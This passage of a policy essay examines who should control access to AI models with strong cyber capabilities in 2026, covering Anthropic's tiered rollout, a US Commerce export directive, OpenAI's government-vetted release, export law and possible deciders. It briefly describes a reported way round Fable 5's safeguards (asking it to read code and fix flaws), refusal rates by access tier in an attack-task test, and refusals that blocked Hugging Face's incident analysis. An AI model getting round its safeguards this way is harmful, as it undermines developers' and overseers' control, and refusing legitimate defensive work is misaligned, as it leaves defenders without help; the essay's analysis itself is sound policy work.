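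Defenders abroad had a different complaint, because many of them could not test for themselves the danger they were hearing about. By June, governments and financial institutions were reviewing the risks Mythos Preview posed to them, according to CyberScoop, and very few of them could have been among the first 50 organisations. The Decoder's *Anthropic scales Project Glasswing to 150 partners across 15 countries* reported that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was due to get access but was apparently still negotiating the terms. ENISA, which advises 27 countries, therefore went without the model for at least the first eight weeks. A bank could at least scan its own code with a public model, but it could not see the code of much of the supplier software it depends on.

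The developer gains from restriction too. Commey observes that controlled access protects a company's subscription revenue and its hold on customers whether or not it makes anyone safer. A company may therefore prefer a longer delay than the public would, although one that profits from open models is biased toward a shorter one.

### How access widened

Anthropic answered many of these complaints within six months, but several of its answers came after GLM-5.3.

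| Date in 2026 | New access | Time since the launch of Glasswing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries | 8 weeks |
| 21 August | Claude Enterprise customers can have Mythos 5 scan their own code | 4½ months |
| 6 October | Vetted security teams can apply for Mythos models | 6 months |
| 8 October | Open-source projects can apply for free scans | 6 months |

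The June expansion did the most to fill the gaps in the first group, adding organisations in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Many of them supply code that other organisations rely on, so a small hospital can benefit without having access to the model, provided that its suppliers write fixes and the hospital can install them.

In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) took this idea further. The company began working with security vendors to put Mythos 5 inside their products. Customers receive results such as a suggested patch, but cannot ask the model for an exploit. Anthropic also announced $35 million in credits for groups that help secure open-source software. Giving people results instead of the model is a sensible way to reach small defenders because it requires less vetting and less skill, but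 it does little for defenders with unusual systems that no vendor's product covers.

The October tiers admitted people whom Glasswing had not chosen, but the lowest tier still restricts its users considerably. The Hacker News reported a test of 50 multi-stage attack tasks in which Claude Opus 5.5 blocked every task for ordinary users and 46 for users with Defense Access. With Red Team Access, it blocked none and completed 34, the same number as with no safeguards. A hospital security team that qualifies only for Defense Access can therefore examine suspicious programs, but it would need a firm with higher access to test its network with a realistic attack.

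Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) announced free scans whose results go straight to maintainers. The company had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws and wanted to avoid that bottleneck. Maintainers have to check the results themselves, so the service suits projects with time to spare. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* says the service is for established, critical projects that already keep up with reports of serious flaws. A lone maintainer who is already behind gains nothing from it, and new projects do not usually qualify.

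The same week, Anthropic began a separate programme that enlisted 11 firms to bring Claude to the people who defend industrial systems (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*). The programme came six months after the launch and was roughly what IAPS had asked for.

Excluded defenders and attackers could both download GLM-5.3 in August. In Commey's terms, both groups had a substitute on the same day, but a download is useful only to people who can run it. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors for Kimi K3. Most hospitals could not run that much hardware themselves, but a state easily could. Defenders can rent the hardware if their rules allow them to send sensitive code to somebody else's machines.

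Commey suggests two arrangements for emergencies in which a defender cannot wait for vetting. An organisation could keep an approved model on its own machines, or a provider could give identified responders temporary access for one case, with secure logs and a later review. Either would have helped Hugging Face get past the refusals it met in July, when its team had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events.

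### Figures that would show whether the window was worth it

The most important missing number is the share of serious flaws for which, by mid-August, software makers had released a fix and most users had installed it. Glasswing's partners could report the total number of flaws they have fixed without naming any of them. Installations are harder to count, but companies that distribute updates automatically know how many customers have received them, and scans of internet-facing servers often reveal which software version each one runs.

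A fixed flaw counts in favour of the window only if attackers would otherwise have used it. An independent team could test this by giving GLM-5.3 the code as it stood in April and recording which of Mythos Preview's findings it can reproduce and exploit. Of those flaws, the ones that users had closed before August are the window's clearest benefit, while the window ended too soon for any still open. Anthropic's ledger would help because it holds a digital fingerprint of each finding that outsiders can compare with the details published later, although the dates come from Anthropic's own records.

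The same team should run Opus 4.6 on the April code with the budget that Mythos Preview had. If the older model finds a flaw at the same cost, that discovery depended more on the credits than on privileged access. If Opus 4.6 found 80% of the important flaws, the argument for the restricted programme would rest on the other 20% and on the time saved by fewer false alarms.

Measuring how much the delay harmed defenders requires figures from those who had to wait. Anthropic could publish how many organisations asked for access before October, what sort of organisations they were and how long each waited. Researchers could then ask them whether attackers broke in during the wait through a flaw that the model finds easily. To weigh that harm against the benefit of the delay, somebody would also have to estimate how many opportunistic attackers would have used Mythos Preview if Anthropic had sold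 it to everyone in April. Misuse of GLM-5.3 offers a first indication, but it would overstate the number for a hosted model, whose provider can block requests and close accounts.

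## Who should decide who gets access

For about two months in the spring of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI decided for themselves who could use their strongest security models. In June, the US government began taking part in those decisions. Its conduct since then is the best available evidence of how a state decides who gets access, though much of that conduct is secret.

### The directive of 12 June

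On 2 June President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), an executive order calling for a voluntary scheme in which a developer may give the government a model with strong cyber capabilities for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using classified tests. The order does not authorise mandatory licensing.

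Ten days later the Commerce Department used a different power to require Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The rule applied even to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company cut off every user that day. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objects that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern.

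The government had not disclosed the letter, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. But Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed Commerce sent it. Bloomberg published the text on 16 June.

The reason for the directive is less well documented. Anthropic understood that somebody had shown officials how to get round Fable's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said the flaws found in the demonstration were minor and already known, and that public models such as GPT-5.5 could also find them. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's briefing, cites press reports that another US company had raised the alarm. Officials have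 not published their evidence, so outsiders cannot tell whether they knew of something worse. American and British officials had reviewed Fable 5 before its release, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank, so they had already had a chance to find the problem.

Commerce first eased its restrictions on 26 June, when it exempted certain trusted partners and their foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. On 30 June it lifted the restrictions on both models, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The wording of the 30 June letter is public only through secondary accounts such as Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Yet on 9 July Mythos 5 was still limited to a few American organisations, according to Quartz (2026). Anthropic no longer needed a licence, so it presumably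 kept that limit by choice or through an informal understanding with officials.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the unpublished rules

OpenAI received no such order. On 26 June, it announced in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that, at the government's request, it would release the model first to a small group of partners whose participation it had shared with officials. It did not specify who chose them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a staff memo reported by The Information that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". According to Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026), OpenAI described the process as sending names and getting feedback. No public government document appears to give the criteria, the list or the number of names that officials rejected.

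According to the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a general release. OpenAI began that release the next day. Until then, only about 20 partners had access to the model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested it, and Altman told CNBC that two cabinet secretaries and the national cyber director took part in the approval. The 13-day delay probably did little harm to the defenders who had to wait. The precedent matters more, and OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

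Later that month CNBC reported, citing unnamed sources, that the government was deciding which companies could use new models from both developers. According to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026), a secondary account of that report, the White House maintained that the arrangement was voluntary.

In August the leading developers agreed to the framework that the June order had called for, but the administration kept it private. People familiar with the briefing, cited by Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, said the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that present national security risks, without clearly defining either term, and appears to leave out open-weight models. Small developers therefore don't know whether they could submit a model, and they fear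 that customers will prefer products with government approval. Conner (2026) reports in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that the text was still unpublished in mid-October.

### Customers and governments abroad

Woodward and Rogoyski describe how businesses and public bodies in allied countries lost access to Fable 5 without warning and usually without any contractual remedy. Some had built it into their daily operations, and their work stopped mid-task. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight. Access returned on 1 July, with tighter safeguards.

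Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis, so Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, likewise expects the directive to make American AI harder to sell abroad.

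In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis rejects the idea that Washington deliberately used a "kill switch" against Europe. He is probably right about the motive, since the directive covered every foreign national and also affected Americans. But a European hospital choosing a supplier has to plan for losing access, whatever the motive. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that in August it was still unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner. Nobody seems to have published a count of the foreign organisations affected, or evidence that the interruption let an attack succeed.

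### Why the law can favour publishing over vetting

Export controls also apply to researchers who share code. Under American rules, giving controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. A laboratory could therefore need a licence to share controlled code with a visiting foreign student.

The rules generally exempt published software and technology that anyone can obtain and pass on freely, as well as the results of basic research that scientists are free to publish and intend to publish. A team that gives an artifact only to vetted people and forbids them to share it may lose both exemptions, as could have happened under the H5N1 plan.

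Whether an export licence is needed depends on the artifact. The intrusion-software controls that the Wassenaar countries agreed in 2013 cover technology for developing intrusion software and products specially designed to generate, deliver or control it, but not the intrusion software itself. A scaffold that writes and launches attacks could well fit that description, whereas a mock network for testing agents probably would not.

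Security researchers complained that the original wording of the Wassenaar export controls could stop them from reporting flaws across borders. In 2017 the member countries exempted technology that people exchange to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an attack. A researcher can therefore explain a flaw to a foreign software maker so the maker can fix it. The exemption does not clearly let her send an attack agent to a foreign laboratory that wants to repeat her experiment, because the laboratory is not fixing a particular flaw and the agent is a tool as well as information.

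Since 2022 the United States has also let exporters send many of these products to most countries without a licence. This exception excludes some countries, and many government users in others. It does not apply if the exporter has reason to know that the recipient will use the product to break into systems without permission. So an American university could probably share an agent with a private laboratory in Germany fairly easily, but sharing it with one in China would be much harder.

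Canadian law, which would govern exports of the Toronto worm, also exempts software in the public domain. The team could in principle avoid these controls by posting the worm online for everyone, including criminals, yet might need a permit to send it to a vetted colleague abroad. Governments could correct this perverse result by exempting approved security research.

Hosted access used to seem like a way to avoid the problem, because Commerce said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export if the user received no source code or technology. The June directive contradicted this by treating access to a model as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls that a considerable stretch, because a user sees the model's answers but never its parameters or code.

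Commerce could reply that a user might train a copy on those answers. The essay points out that the deemed-export rule excludes compiled programs, even though a determined recipient can reverse-engineer the source code from them. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered the government's legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. Because Commerce has withdrawn the directive, the court may never settle the question.

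### Four possible deciders

| Decider | What it knows | What it stands to gain | Whom it answers to | How an applicant can appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | How the model behaves and, if it is hosted, what users do with it | Revenue, publicity, an advantage over rivals | Owners, customers and regulators | Usually by reapplying to the same company |
| University | The artifact and the research field | Reputation, grants, avoiding a scandal | Its governing board and funders | Often no set route; Toronto has announced none |
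| Independent body | Applications to several holders, if they share them | Continued funding and a good name | Its board and donors, or a legislature | To a separate panel, if its rules provide one |
| State | Secret intelligence about applicants | Public safety, diplomatic leverage, tools for its own spies | Voters, legislators and courts | Through the courts, on narrow grounds |

The developer has an advantage in deciding who gets access because it can watch what happens after approval and act at once. But it also has a conflict of interest, which is strongest when the applicant is a competitor or a researcher who wants to show that the product is unsafe.

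A university can judge whether a proposed experiment makes sense, but it may know little about a foreign applicant and has few staff to investigate one. It could share the decision with an outside body, as US policy required for certain risky pathogen research. From 2015, institutions with federal funding had to have committees that reviewed this research, and the funding agency had to approve the plan for managing the risk. A similar arrangement for attack agents would add a check from outside the worm makers' own institution.

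An independent reviewer such as IBBIS has no product to sell to applicants. If several laboratories used the same reviewer, it could also notice when someone refused by one laboratory applied to another with a different story. But it cannot detect misuse unless the holder shares its logs, and it may depend on funding from the companies whose artifacts it guards.

The government has information about hostile applicants that nobody else has. But in June it apparently had little expertise to spare. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) notes that the main civilian cybersecurity agency had lost a third of its staff. The government can also be in a dispute with the company it is judging. In February the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk because the company insisted on limits to military use of Claude, and a federal judge found that designation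 unconstitutional. The administration's allies deny that the dispute influenced the June directive.

Appeals are the state's weakest point so far. The June order creates no rights enforceable against the government, and the export-control statute rules out the usual way to challenge a federal agency's decision. A refused customer would have to argue that officials had exceeded their legal powers or violated the Constitution, which is expensive and slow.

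### Regulator-run tiers, and use behind closed doors

In the autumn of 2026, Toh and Jain proposed that developers should no longer decide who gets access. Their scheme sorts AI systems into three tiers, for learning, exploration and frontier work. Assessors would rate each system on its capability, its autonomy, the consequences of failure in its field, and its purpose and safety record. They would place it in the highest tier that any of these ratings indicates, so a developer could not get lighter rules for a powerful attack agent by calling it a teaching tool. Anyone could use systems in the lowest tier, but only vetted organisations could use those in the highest tier, whose parameters nobody could download.

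Developers could assign the tiers themselves, which is quick but unverified. Legislators could set fixed thresholds, which would carry authority but be slow and coarse. Toh and Jain prefer independent evaluators, such as national AI safety institutes, working to criteria from an international standards body. They compare that body to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the technical rules that computers use to communicate.

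Companies follow IETF standards mostly so that their products work together, and they gain no such benefit from refusing customers, which weakens the comparison. The institutes are also less independent than the proposal implies, since Britain's and America's both belong to government departments. And a ban on downloading frontier models would bind only developers in countries that adopted it, so it might not have stopped Z.ai from releasing GLM-5.3.

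Nobody seems to have replied directly to the proposal, but opponents of licensing have made objections that apply to it. R Street, an American think tank that favours free markets, argued after the June directive that every model will have flaws that need fixing and that these are not a national security crisis. Adam Thierer, a fellow at R Street, called the August framework a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Public criteria would address his complaint about secrecy, but not the one about the burden on developers.

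Writing for the Brennan Center, Amos Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must also cover risky uses of advanced models out of public view. Even a perfect list of approved customers would not have prevented the July intrusion at Hugging Face, because it began inside OpenAI's own tests. The August framework may address part of this. Nolan, citing Axios, reports that companies would hold a submitted model in a high-security environment during the review, log access in detail and limit their own employees' use.

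A developer could object that its staff must use an unreleased model heavily to find its faults, so strict limits might make the eventual release less safe. That supports controlling how staff use the model, for example with isolated networks and independent inspections, more than it supports leaving internal use alone. The case for controlling internal use applies to governments too, because an intelligence agency that tests a model may want to keep using it, and an office inside the same government is poorly placed to stop it.

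The Brennan Center suggested in June that Congress could set up and fund an independent authority to test advanced models and perhaps license them. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, would put oversight in a civilian-led federal framework. Either approach would need a law. Just Security points out that the administration could not lawfully have imposed a licensing scheme through the June order without statutory authority.

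### Evidence that would favour one decider

To compare the four fairly, an outside team could prepare several hundred realistic applications, some from honest researchers and some with invented credentials, and ask a developer, a university committee, an independent panel and a government office to judge each one. The team could count mistakes and also change one detail of an application at a time. If the developer refused more applications that named a rival company, or the government refused more that named one of its critics, that would be good evidence of bias. If the government caught many impostors whom everyone else approved, it should at least be able to object to applicants.

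Official files already contain some evidence. The government could disclose how many of OpenAI's proposed partners it rejected and, after a delay, how many of those rejections depended on information OpenAI lacked. If hardly any did, the government's approval slowed access and added little protection.

The June directive should be tested separately. An independent laboratory could apply the reported technique to Fable 5 as it stood on 12 June and to the public models of that date, then compare the flaws each found and the exploits each built. If the results were similar, as Anthropic maintains, Commerce disrupted a service for very little security gain. If Fable 5 performed much better, the government had found a danger that the developer had missed or played down, which would considerably strengthen the case for letting the government overrule developers.
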